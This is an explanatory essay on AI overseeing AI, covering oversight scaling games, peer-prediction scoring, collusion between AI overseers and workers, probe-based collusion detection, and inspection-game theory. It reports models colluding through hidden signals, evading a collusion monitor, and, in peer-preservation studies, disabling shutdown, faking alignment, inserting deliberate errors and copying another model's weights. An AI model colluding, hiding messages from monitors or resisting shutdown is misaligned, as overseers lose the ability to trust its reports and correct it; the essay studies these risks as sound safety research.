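All these experiments use a judge that is somewhat weaker than the debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had many language models play games in which a Guard tries to prevent something and a Houdini, named after the escape artist, tries to get away with it. From the results they gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in points into a chance of winning:

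*P*(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400))

Here *E*<sub>G</sub> is the Guard's rating and *E*<sub>H</sub> is the Houdini's. With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time, and if its rating is 400 points lower it wins about one game in eleven.

They then plotted skill in each role against general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots. They expected a curve with three parts. A model too weak to understand the game stays at a low, flat level. Above some threshold, its skill rises in a straight line until it plays perfectly, after which more intelligence makes no difference. A simple counting game produced this shape. In the four games meant to resemble oversight, a straight line alone was often enough to fit the results.

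In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer through discussion. In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard inspects it. In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens.

| Game | How skill changes as general ability rises | Estimated success of oversight |
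|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guard improves, Houdini barely changes | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both improve, Guard faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini improves much faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard improves, Houdini barely changes | 9.4% |

The last column gives the chance of successfully overseeing a system whose general rating is 400 points above that of the first trusted Guard. The calculation allows for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of three stages works 80 per cent of the time, all three work only 51 per cent of the time. The best number of stages therefore depends on the game. If the Houdini has the advantage over an equally able Guard, it is generally best to attempt the whole gap in one stage.

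Debate's figure overstates how well oversight works, because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time. In Wargames, the Guard gains more from intelligence than the Houdini does, but it starts so far behind that oversight usually fails. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their malicious programs worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker Houdinis.

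Engels and colleagues instructed models to play hostile roles instead of training them to be hostile, and the models are now old. The estimates also assume that the fitted trends continue without levelling off and that each stage is independent, but in mutual oversight, a Guard that is fooled once may pass its mistake on to every later stage. The percentages show why a design that works with a small gap in ability may fail with a larger one, but because of these limitations they are not a forecast for today's systems.

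### Paying overseers to agree

Debate needs a judge who can at least settle the last point in an argument. Peer prediction is meant to work without one, by rewarding a report according to how it compares with other reports on the same case. In the simplest version, two overseers examine a software update separately, and each gets 1 point if their reports match.

Suppose one update in five is faulty, and two overseers, A and B, each independently classify any update correctly 90 per cent of the time. If A finds a fault, there is a 65 per cent chance that B has found one too, so A does best to report it, as long as it expects B to report honestly. If A finds no fault, there is an 88 per cent chance that B has found none either, so A again does best to report honestly. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, even though nobody checks the reports against the right answer.

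Approving everything is also an equilibrium. If B always reports "no fault", A can match it only by doing the same. The two overseers then agree every time and earn 1 point per update without doing any work, whereas two honest overseers agree on only 82 per cent of updates and so earn less.

When faults are rare, honest reporting can stop being an equilibrium. If only one update in twenty is faulty, most of A's alarms are false, and B raises the same alarm only 36 per cent of the time. A then earns more by keeping quiet about an apparent fault. The developer could restore the honest equilibrium by awarding 3 points when both overseers report a fault and 1 point when both report none. An honest pair would then earn an average of 0.92 points per update. But a pair that reported a fault every time would earn 3, so the overseers would have an incentive to reject every update, where before they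 had one to approve every update. Each might learn to do this from its own rewards, without any agreement between them.

More elaborate scoring can do better in practice. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) describes work by Qiu and colleagues (2026), who scored models' answers by having an expert model predict how likely one model's answer was, given another's. Training on these scores restored most of the accuracy that a model had lost when it was deliberately trained to deceive. The method worked better when the participating models were larger relative to the expert, which is encouraging for overseers that are weaker than the models they oversee.

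### Peer discipline

Bergemann and colleagues use the same idea to control what agents do as well as what they report. In their scheme, which they call peer discipline, each agent's private information is also evidence about what the other agents know, so a designer can treat an agent's report as a bet on the others' reports.

Their example, put in terms of software, has two agents and an update that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each agent runs its own test. If the update is safe, both tests pass. If it is unsafe, one agent's test, chosen at random, fails and the other's passes. People want the agents to release the update only if it is safe, but each agent prefers to release it regardless. An agent whose test fails therefore has an incentive to report a pass.

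That agent also knows that the other test must have passed, because the two never fail together. An agent whose own test passes is less sure, and gives the other test a two-thirds chance of having passed. The designer uses these beliefs to score each report against the other agent's:

| | Other agent reports a pass | Other agent reports a fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports a pass** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
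| **Agent reports a fail** | 1 | −1 |

Reporting a fail amounts to a confident bet that the other agent will report a pass, and reporting a pass is a more cautious bet on the same outcome. If the other agent is honest, an agent whose test failed gets 1 for admitting it and 7/9 for lying. An agent whose test passed averages 5/9 for telling the truth (2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9) and 1/3 for lying. Honesty earns 2/9 more in both cases.

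The rest of the scheme deals with the agents' actions. The designer tells them to release the update if both report a pass, and to hold it back otherwise. The reward subtracts exactly what an agent would gain from releasing the update, and disobeying carries an unlimited penalty. Only the score can then influence the agents' choices, so both report the truth.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that the method can make agents follow any rule they are able to carry out, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. There must be a limited number of possible types of agent, and the designer must know what each type wants and what it believes about the others. Any two types must hold different beliefs, because otherwise no bet could tell them apart. The designer must also be able to make rewards as large as necessary. If an agent could gain 10 points by lying in this example, the designer would have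 to multiply all the scores by at least 45. The model also assumes that rewards leave agents' underlying preferences unchanged, whereas rewards in training can change what an AI system is inclined to do.

The proof shows that honesty is an equilibrium, but it doesn't rule out others. In the example, one agent could always report a fail while the other always reports a pass, whatever their tests show. Neither gains by changing alone, because the first agent's payoff would fall from 1 to 7/9 and the second's from 1/9 to −1. The agents would then never release a safe update.

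Under narrower conditions, designers can create rewards that leave only one equilibrium. Suppose two agents each set a dial. One privately prefers a setting 10 points too high and the other a setting 10 points too low, and each loses the square of its distance from the setting it prefers. If the designer adds a penalty for each agent of 4.5 times the square of the gap between the two dials, the agents choose settings only 1 point too high and 1 point too low. A larger penalty brings both closer to the correct setting. The designer doesn't need to know which agent leans which way, only that their biases are equal and opposite. If both preferred a setting 10 points too high, both would choose it and incur no penalty.

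### Competition between misaligned models

Opposite biases can also help someone who asks several AI systems for advice. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) models a user who has to make a decision and consults several AI systems that know things she doesn't. Each system tries to influence her decision for its own ends. Before any conversation, the systems or their developers commit to how the systems will respond. The user sees these commitments, talks to the systems in private and does what seems best to her.

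The main condition is that some weighted average of the models' utilities, or payoffs, comes close to the user's own. For example, suppose a doctor consults medical models sponsored by drug companies. Each model's utility is higher when patients recover, but also when the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drugs. Since every drug has one manufacturer, these biases cancel out in the average if all the companies take part. The average may then match the doctor's utility even though no single model's does. Formally, the weighted average, after adding or subtracting a constant, must differ from the user's utility by no more than *ε* for any action in any circumstances.

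In any Nash equilibrium, the user then does at most 2*ε* worse on average than she would with a perfectly aligned model, provided that such a model could have led her to her best decision. Suppose she did worse than that in some equilibrium. Any one of the models could switch to giving her the advice an aligned model would give. She would then make the same best decision whichever model had switched, and would gain more than 2*ε*. Because the weighted average of the models' utilities stays within *ε* of hers, it would rise too. At least one model would therefore benefit from switching, so this could not have been an equilibrium.

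The user needs to understand how each model will respond, though she doesn't need to know the weights or which model is the most honest. Understanding the models' responses is difficult when they are more capable than she is. The argument also covers only one model switching at a time, so it doesn't rule out a side deal among several. If all the medical models favoured drugs over other treatments, every weighted average would favour drugs too.

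Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of models can match a person's values better than any single model. They used a language model with a hand-written prompt to stand in for a person and had it judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. They created up to 100 AI "personas" by rewording the prompt. The best weighted average of the personas' judgements was substantially closer to the original judgements than the best single persona was. They found the same for film ratings, using real people's average ratings as the target. This supports the idea that averaging removes random errors. It is much weaker evidence about competing companies' models, because the personas were all variations on one prompt and most of them were unlikely to share a strong bias away from the original.

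In a simpler arrangement, the user tests all the models and then deals only with the one that serves her best. Competition to be chosen gives a similar guarantee, without requiring that an aligned model could lead her to the best decision. In simulations where each model repeatedly adjusted its strategy to the others', the user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and sometimes much better. The simulated models had exactly specified objectives and could calculate their best responses, so these results don't establish that language models in training would reach the same outcome.

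## Collusion between overseers and the systems they watch

The reward schemes above mostly discourage one system from cheating while the others behave honestly. They can fail when two systems change their behaviour together. For example, if A approves B's careless code and B later approves A's, both save effort. This is collusion, and it differs from a blind spot because the colluding overseer finds the fault but doesn't report it.

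### Would capable systems make a deal?

Drexler argues that designers can make such deals very hard to sustain. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), adapted from a section of his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for selfish, possibly dishonest systems far more capable than people. Yudkowsky has argued against him directly and disagrees with almost every step of his argument.

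Drexler argues that collusion gets harder as the number of AI systems grows. If any one critic can expose a misleading answer, all of them must stay silent for collusion to succeed. Yudkowsky replies that adding systems doesn't help if they all gain from colluding. If twenty systems much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he thinks it is hubris to expect people to get one of them to betray the rest. He argues that each system could predict how the others reason and cooperate with those that would cooperate in return. People could not join such a pact because they can't predict the systems' reasoning well enough.

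Drexler also wants the systems to have different and often opposed objectives, as auditors and the firms they audit do. But systems with different goals can still gain from a deal. Suppose two systems each want a resource that people now hold, and each values having it at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If they seize it together and toss a coin, each expects 0.5, rather than the 0 it gets while people keep the resource. The gain disappears only if their goals are exactly opposed. If each values the other's success at −1, the coin toss is worth 0 on average, the same as leaving the resource with people. Yudkowsky accepts that a system might betray another with exactly opposed goals, but he doubts that developers can set goals that precisely with present training methods. Some of his critics expect any such alliance to break up once one member can overpower the other, but that would do little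 to help people if it happened after the seizure.

Drexler's remaining conditions limit what the systems know. He would let information flow only through a few narrow channels and use fixed models that treat each problem as a single decision, with no memory of earlier ones. He would also leave much of the information about their general situation out of their training. A system in that position can't easily find partners to collude with or punish a partner that reports it. Yet *Who Else Is In?* (2026) found that language-model agents could identify willing partners from clues in ordinary public discussion, and that monitors that could read the whole conversation missed many of these exchanges. Isolation can also fail outright. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents found an unsanctioned way to communicate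 in July 2026.

Drexler expects designers to adopt his conditions anyway, because several different critics find more errors than one and fixed models give more stable results. This is plausible for a system that answers questions. Mutual oversight fits his conditions less well, since the same systems may interact repeatedly, see each other's decisions and learn from them.

These points reflect an underlying disagreement about what a capable AI system is. Drexler sees intelligence as a property of systems that perform tasks, such as proposing plans or finding flaws in them, and thinks these systems don't need lasting aims of their own. Yudkowsky expects training to produce minds that care about the world outside the task. Whether debate is safe from collusion depends on who is right. Its rewards are zero-sum, so two debaters that want only reward cannot both gain from a deal, but they may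 both gain by misleading the judge if they want something outside the debate.

*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that misaligned systems would search hardest for a deal just before they finished helping people build a powerful AI that reliably serves human interests. Finishing that work would end their last chance to take control, and it is also when people would most need them to be honest. Monitors also have to be smart enough to understand the other systems' tricks, yet limited enough that people needn't fear the monitors will betray them.

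Neither side has a proof. Drexler says that dismissing a promising approach should require something like a theorem. Yudkowsky answers that some set of highly capable systems would surely fail to cooperate, but that present training methods may not produce such a set. He finds it easier to believe that developers could stop weaker systems from cooperating, but asks how those weaker systems could protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler would use the weaker systems to design and test defences in advance.

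A middle position is that Drexler's argument holds for large, carefully designed groups and Yudkowsky's holds for pairs. On this view, collusion in an unconstrained two-player game, such as debate, becomes almost certain as the players become more capable. Designers can also limit what the systems can influence. For example, an AI system might only give hints to a conventional scheduling program that checks every timetable itself. Good hints speed the program up and bad ones slow it down, but neither can make it accept a wrong answer, so the hints are a poor channel for collusion.

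### When reporting pays

A simple calculation shows why pairs are more exposed to collusion than groups. An overseer that has found a fault can report it once for a reward *R*, or stay silent and receive a benefit *s* in every round, for example because the worker approves the overseer's own poor work in return. Since the arrangement may not last, suppose each round counts *δ* times as much as the one before, where *δ* is less than 1. Silence is then worth *s* + *δs* + *δ*²*s* + … = *s*/(1 − *δ*), and the overseer does better by staying silent if this exceeds *R*. With *s* = 1, *δ* = 0.95 and *R* = 10, silence is worth 20, so the overseer stays silent.

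Now suppose that auditors have a 5 per cent chance of discovering the deal in each round, which costs the overseer 5 and ends the deal. The value of silence, *V*, is this round's benefit, minus the expected penalty, plus the value of carrying on if the deal survives:

*V* = 1 − 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 0.95 × *V*

This gives *V* = (1 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.9025), or about 7.7, so the overseer does better to report. Most of the fall from 20 comes from the risk that the deal will end, since silence would be worth only 10.3 even without a penalty. A 3.5 per cent chance of discovery per round is enough to make reporting the better choice, so the auditors can be far from perfect.

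Colluders also have to worry that one of their own will report the deal. Suppose there are no auditors, but each member believes that any other member has a 1 per cent chance of reporting in each round, in which case the rest would lose 5, as before. Silence is still worth 16 in a pair, but only 4.3 in a group of ten, where any of nine others might report, so every member of the larger group would rather report at once.

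This assumes that the members decide independently, which copies of one model may not do. If two copies reason identically in identical situations, they both stay silent or both report, so neither can betray the other first. Suppose the developer rewards only the first report, and chance decides which copy's report arrives first. If both report, each copy gains 10 half the time and loses 5 the other half, an average gain of 2.5. Copies would stay silent where unrelated systems would report, and adding more copies makes reporting even less attractive.

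| Situation | Value of silence | Value of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| No risk of discovery | 20 | 10 |
| Auditors discover 5% of deals per round | 7.7 | 10 |
| Pair, 1% chance per round that the partner reports | 16.0 | 10 |
| Group of ten, 1% chance per round for each other member | 4.3 | 10 |
| Two identical copies, 5% audits, only first report rewarded | 7.7 | 2.5 |
| Ten identical copies, 5% audits, only first report rewarded | 7.7 | −3.5 |

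The developer could restore the incentive by paying every copy that reports. It could also give the copies different information, so they no longer face identical situations.

All these figures depend on the developer controlling the reward. *If Anyone Builds It*'s companion page compares people to a few children who govern a city of sociopaths and keep a chest of treasure to reward informers. The children probably lose power once the sociopaths can take the chest. Suppose two systems could seize a reward fund of 1,000 points and split it equally, but each would lose 5 points if the attempt failed. With about a 3 per cent chance of success, the expected gain for each is 0.03 × 500 − 0.97 × 5, which is just over the 10 points for reporting. Larger rewards for reporting may need a larger fund, which the systems would gain more by seizing. The incentive to report therefore works only if other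 security measures keep the reward out of the systems' reach.

### Bribing a supervisor

Economists have studied the same problem in companies. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole modelled a principal, such as a company's owner, who employs an agent to do a job and a supervisor to watch the agent. The agent knows whether conditions make the job easy or hard. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the conditions, and can hide that proof but cannot forge it. The owner sees only the output, so an agent with an easy job can slack and blame hard conditions.

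Suppose an agent gains 4 by passing off an easy job as a hard one. If the supervisor has proof that the job was easy, the agent will pay up to 4 to keep the supervisor quiet. To prevent the bribe, the owner must pay the supervisor at least 4 for handing over the proof. Tirole showed that the owner does no worse with contracts that prevent bribes than with contracts that allow them, because it can pay the supervisor whatever the agent would have offered. The threat of bribery still costs the owner money, even when no bribes are paid. The owner can lower that cost by expecting less effort on hard jobs and paying less for them, which leaves agents less to gain from a false claim.

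An AI worker may have nothing to offer an overseer that only oversees, but under mutual oversight each system can approve the other's work in exchange for approval of its own. Changing partners frequently would make such deals harder to arrange, as does a longer ring of overseers. AI overseers also tend to submit judgements, which are easier to invent than the evidence in Tirole's model, so a large reward for reports could tempt an overseer to accuse honest workers, or to demand favours for leaving them alone. However, if a developer can check the reports, it can outbid a bribe more cheaply than a company can, because training reward costs almost nothing to hand out.

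### Lessons from human cartels

Governments have other tools against collusion besides rewarding supervisors. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) sort these tools into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance, and ask how each could apply to AI.

In 2016 the European Commission fined a cartel of truck manufacturers 2.93 billion euros. An AI system that colludes could instead lose reward, tools or access. In a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024), described by Idowu and colleagues, pricing algorithms learned to collude, but collusion almost disappeared when a large enough penalty applied to prices above the market average. Outside a simulation, a developer may not know which agent, or which part of its training, produced the collusion. A company can also change a banned model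 slightly and release it under a new name. If the penalty covers every kind of coordination, agents may stop cooperating on legitimate work.

The truck manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of around 1.2 billion euros because it revealed the cartel it belonged to. Such leniency gives each member a reason to confess before the others do, and a developer could likewise spare the first agent that hands over its records. Banerjee (2023) proposed a version for pricing algorithms that guarantees the revenue of the first one to cut its price if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. In theory, the guarantee could break the cartel without ever being paid out. But an agent that drifted into collusion during training may have nothing that corresponds to knowing about it, and so nothing to confess. Agents might also file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect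 the reward.

Monitoring for collusion is easier in some ways with AI than with people. Regulators can search bids and prices for suspicious patterns, but they can't rerun a meeting without a certain remark. A developer can replay an episode with some of the communication removed and see whether the agents still coordinate. But the results are hard to interpret, because two models with similar training may act alike without any agreement. Agents may also disguise their coordination if they learn which patterns lead to penalties.

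Market designers try to make collusion difficult in advance. In an open auction, cartel members can see and punish any member who breaks the agreement, whereas a sealed bid lets a member undercut the others before they notice. AI overseers could similarly submit verdicts without seeing one another's, and could work under changing pseudonyms. Idowu and colleagues cite Keppo and colleagues (2025), who found less collusion among language-model agents when there were more of them and their algorithms were more varied. This supports Drexler's claims about numbers and diversity, at least for pricing. But restricting communication also hinders useful cooperation and may leave an agent unable to report a deal it knows about.

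Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team that trains agents should not set the thresholds for detecting collusion, and that developers should rotate overseers, as agencies rotate staff who might grow too close to an industry. In the calculation above, rotation lowers *δ*. If two systems work together for fewer than ten rounds on average, each does better by reporting, even without audits. But thousands of agents may interact millions of times a day, which is too many interactions for people to review. Automating the review adds another overseer that the agents might learn to exploit.

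Penalties and leniency work only if colluders face a real chance of being caught, since a colluder that expects never to be punished has no reason to confess. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect collusion that agents keep out of their messages.

### Looking for collusion inside the models

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, used probes, simple classifiers that read the numerical activity inside a model. They built NARCBench, a set of tests in which some groups of agents collude and others don't. In its core scenarios, four agents discuss a decision and vote between two options. In the colluding groups, two of the agents first agree in a private channel to push the worse option. The 50 scenarios cover 17 fields, including medicine and finance.

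The probe gives each agent a suspicion score, and a further calculation combines these into a group score. One method takes the highest score, while another compares the two most suspicious agents with the other two. Rose and colleagues report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

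All four models, from the Llama, GPT-OSS, Qwen and DeepSeek families, reached 1.00 on the core scenarios. Outsiders can inspect the internal activity of these models. Rose and colleagues then applied the probes, without retraining, to a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and tells a partner when to raise its bets. The two agents invent a code before each game and hide the signals in ordinary table talk. The best method for each model scored between 0.99 and 1.00. By contrast, Oxford Engineering reports that Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion when it read the same talk for suspicious behaviour.

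These scores make detection look easier than it would be in use. The best method differed from model to model, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to choose. The probes did worse on scenarios such as sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. When Rose and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1 per cent of honest groups set off an alarm, the best method caught 38 per cent of colluding groups in a test with Llama 3.1 70B. By the calculation above, even a modest chance of discovery can deter collusion, but at that threshold a company with 10,000 honest interactions a day would have to deal with 100 false alarms daily.

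A more serious problem is that the colluding agents in NARCBench had all been told to collude, and the honest agents had not. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested whether probes detect this instruction instead of the agent's decision by adding agents that received the instruction and refused it. A NARCBench-style probe could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained on data that included refusers separated the two groups perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction from the text the model processed.

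Mohsin and Rahman also found that the timing of the test matters. NARCBench's core scenarios let the probe read the group after the vote. In their version, a rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option scored 0.990 at detecting successful collusion. Before the vote, when people could still prevent the harm, the rule found nothing. Reading the discussion wasn't much better, because in 57 per cent of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote.

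In mutual oversight, collusion would probably come from training, so there would be no instruction for a probe to detect. Mohsin and Rahman therefore trained some agents to collude and gave them the same instructions as honest agents. The probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995, but at the threshold from the earlier tests it also flagged more than a fifth of honest groups. The training material came from agents that had followed an instruction to collude, so the probe may have detected traces of those agents' style. When Mohsin and Rahman instead told colluding agents about the monitor and asked them to evade it, the share of attempts it caught fell from 87 to 55 per cent. Agents trained against the probe might evade it even more often.

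The NARCBench study's closest test of mutual oversight gave the weakest results. Rose and colleagues used a set-up from Shi and colleagues (2026) in which two agents accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds. A limit on message length stops the agents from sending enough for a proper check, and nobody tells them to collude. At least one agent still colluded in 229 of 480 rounds, and only two of those rounds contained explicit reasoning about collusion. Three of the five detection methods did no better than chance, and the best reached 0.73. Rose and colleagues could not tell whether the agents colluded deliberately or judged badly. Text monitors may do better with other models. In transcripts that Shi and colleagues had released, agents discussed collusion openly, and Mohsin and Rahman found that a simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89.

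Probes also need access to every agent's internal activity. Drexler's argument is a reason to use overseers with different histories, which might mean models from rival companies, but those companies would then have to let someone inspect their models' internals.

### Models that protect other models

An overseer might also stay silent without any deal, because it tends to protect other AI systems. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by researchers at two campuses of the University of California, tested models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 in situations where obeying would shut down another AI system. In one scenario, described by Toback in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026), a fictional company tells Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server.

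Every model sometimes acted to protect the other system, although nobody had given it that goal. Models put deliberate errors in their answers, disabled shutdown processes, pretended to be aligned and copied the other system's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another location. The deliberate errors matter most for oversight, because an overseer could protect a peer by giving a false verdict. However, the situations were artificial, and finding the behaviour in every model does not show that it is common in ordinary work.

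The cause is uncertain. The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". The models might also be imitating the way people protect one another in their training texts. Neither explanation requires the models to bargain or expect anything in return, so breaking up pairs and cutting off private channels might not help.

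Such a tendency could also make harsh sanctions counterproductive. In the earlier example with auditors, reporting was worth 10 and silence 7.7. If a report leads to the other system's shutdown, and training has given the overseer an aversion to shutdown worth more than 2.3 points, the overseer does better by staying silent. A developer might get honest reports more often by correcting the fault and keeping the system running, although a system that risks only a correction has less reason to avoid faults. Researchers could measure this trade-off by showing overseers the same faults and varying only what happens to the system at fault.

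## Why game theory does not pick out one equilibrium

Harsher sanctions can backfire even when an overseer has no wish to protect the system it checks, because an overseer that expects less cheating has less reason to look for it. The opening example of the worker and the overseer was a small case of this, and a version of the inspection game, which game theorists have debated for decades. Their debate is a good guide to what a developer can learn from theory under the easiest conditions, where the rules and payoffs are fixed and known to everyone, and every player is rational.

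### The inspection game

Suppose a worker gains 4 if it cheats undetected, loses 12 if the overseer catches it, and gets 0 for honest work. Each inspection lowers the overseer's payoff by 1, and each catch raises it by 5. The method from the opening example gives a single equilibrium. The worker cheats on 20 per cent of jobs, which is the overseer's loss from an inspection divided by its gain from a catch (1/5). The overseer inspects 25 per cent of jobs, which is the worker's gain divided by the sum of its gain and its loss (4/16). Cheating therefore goes undetected on 15 per cent of all jobs.

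If the developer doubles the penalty to 24, the inspection rate falls to 4/28, or about 14 per cent. As before, the cheating rate doesn't change, so undetected cheating rises to about 17 per cent. Rewarding honesty has the same effect as punishing dishonesty. Only the reforms that change the overseer's payoffs reduce cheating:

| Reform | Cheating | Inspection | Undetected cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
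| None | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| Penalty doubled to 24 | 20% | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Worker receives 2 for honest work | 20% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| A catch earns 10 instead of 5 | 10% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Inspecting costs 0.5 instead of 1 | 10% | 25% | 7.5% |

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, drew a general lesson from this result. A driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of meeting the police as fixed, like the chance of rain, because the police patrol less when drivers obey the law. Tsebelis used the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a rational opponent like the weather, and argued that it lay behind the common belief that heavier penalties reduce crime. By his reasoning, the way to reduce violations is to change the monitors' payoffs. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies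 the same result to a model that solves problems and another that audits it.

In the strongest reply, *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (1992), the economists Hirshleifer and Rasmusen showed that the result fails if the policy-maker moves first. In the example, an overseer that commits to inspecting 26 per cent of jobs makes cheating worth less than honest work, so a worker that knows this never cheats. With the doubled penalty, 15 per cent is enough. Harsher penalties then do help, because full deterrence takes fewer inspections. Tsebelis had considered such a case and argued that police who catch nobody will soon want to patrol less. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can hold the inspection rate fixed. A developer can do so more easily than a police chief, since a simple program can pick jobs for inspection at random. A developer may also gain a credible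 commitment by leaving the choice to a separately rewarded overseer, but then risks collusion.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen added that even when both sides move at once, the result holds only if the players have a few separate options and the change in payoffs is small enough. For example, if the penalty were so light that a worker was better off cheating even if caught, it would cheat every time, and a large enough increase in the penalty would change its behaviour.

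Other critics questioned the form of the game. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco argued that the players meet repeatedly, and Ordeshook argued that the game needs more than two players. Tsebelis answered with two more models in *Penalty and Crime* (1993). In one, neither side fully knows the other's payoffs, and in the other, the players have more strategies. He reached the same conclusion in both. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) rejects the assumption that players are perfectly rational and deliberately randomise, and instead models them as two finite populations that adapt.

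Experiments with people only partly support Tsebelis. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes a game with 196 participants, in which some could steal 5 points from each other and others could pay to inspect them. The punishment was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the rest. In theory, the higher punishment should have cut inspections from 83 to 20 per cent and left theft at 50 per cent, but both fell. Rauhut and Junker concluded that punishment deters people because they are not fully rational. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) describes an experiment with 200 participants that changed the inspectors' rewards instead. Larger rewards reduced theft, as expected, but also increased inspections, which the theory does not predict.

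Better rewards for overseers reduced cheating both in theory and in the laboratory, whereas harsher penalties did so only in the laboratory. Developers would therefore be safer changing overseers' rewards. The effect of penalties on AI systems is harder to predict, because these systems may be more or less calculating than the participants in these experiments.

### Two overseers that might both stop watching

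The inspection game at least has only one equilibrium. Suppose instead that two systems, A and B, each decide whether to watch the other. People act on a report only if both systems' logs support it, so a system that watches alone does the work without achieving anything.

| | B watches | B doesn't watch |
|---|---|---|
| **A watches** | A 3, B 3 | A −1, B 0 |
| **A doesn't watch** | A 0, B −1 | A 0, B 0 |

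If both systems watch, either one would lower its payoff from 3 to 0 by stopping. If neither watches, either one would lower its payoff from 0 to −1 by starting. Both situations are therefore equilibria, and two rational systems that know everything about this game could end up in either. Peer prediction has the same difficulty, since approving everything was an equilibrium alongside honest reporting.

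Which equilibrium the two systems reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will watch with probability *b*, A's expected payoff from watching is 3*b* − (1 − *b*) = 4*b* − 1, so A should watch if *b* is above 25 per cent. B's decision depends in the same way on what it expects from A, so A's estimate of *b* depends on what A thinks B expects. The payoffs don't determine where this chain of expectations ends. In a third equilibrium, each system watches a quarter of the time, but a slight shift in either system's expectations is enough to move them away from it.

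Game theorists have suggested several rules for choosing between equilibria, a problem called equilibrium selection. Players might choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone, or the one that is the better bet for a player with no idea what the other will do. In this game both rules favour watching, because if the other system is equally likely to watch or not, watching brings 1 on average and not watching brings 0. But if a system that watches alone loses 4 instead of 1, watching is the better choice only when the other system is more than 57 per cent likely to watch, up from 25 per cent. Watching together is still best for both systems, but not watching is now the better bet. Rational players could follow either rule, and both outcomes remain equilibria.

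Systems in larger groups may need much more confidence in each other. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, but all ten systems in a group have to watch for any of them to benefit. Each should then watch only if it thinks the chance that all nine others will watch is above 25 per cent. If the nine decide independently, that requires each of them to watch with a probability of at least 86 per cent.

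Tsebelis wrote that he knew of no account of such games in which the players choose an equilibrium without an outside signal. A developer could provide that signal by setting every system to watch at the start and telling each one that the others are watching too. This may well work, because a system that believes the announcement has good reason to watch. But if the systems come from several companies, someone has to make an announcement that all of the systems believe.

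### Punishing those who do not punish

A group could also try to keep its members watching by punishing any that stop. But punishing takes effort too, so the group needs a way to deal with members that don't punish. The political scientist Robert Axelrod modelled this problem in 1986. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt his simulations in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* and found that his best-known result depended on how long he ran them.

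In Axelrod's basic model, 20 agents have opportunities to defect. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. An agent that sees the defection can punish it, which takes 9 points from the defector and 2 from the punisher. Since the punisher alone gives up points for a benefit everyone shares, agents that rarely punish tend to do better and leave more copies in the next generation. Punishment eventually dies out and defection becomes normal.

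Axelrod then added a metanorm, a rule that agents should also punish anyone they see letting a defector go unpunished. The punisher and the punished each lost as many points as they would when a defector was punished. He ran this version five times for 100 generations each, and the norm against defection held every time. Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm usually held for the first 100 generations but had usually collapsed by the end.

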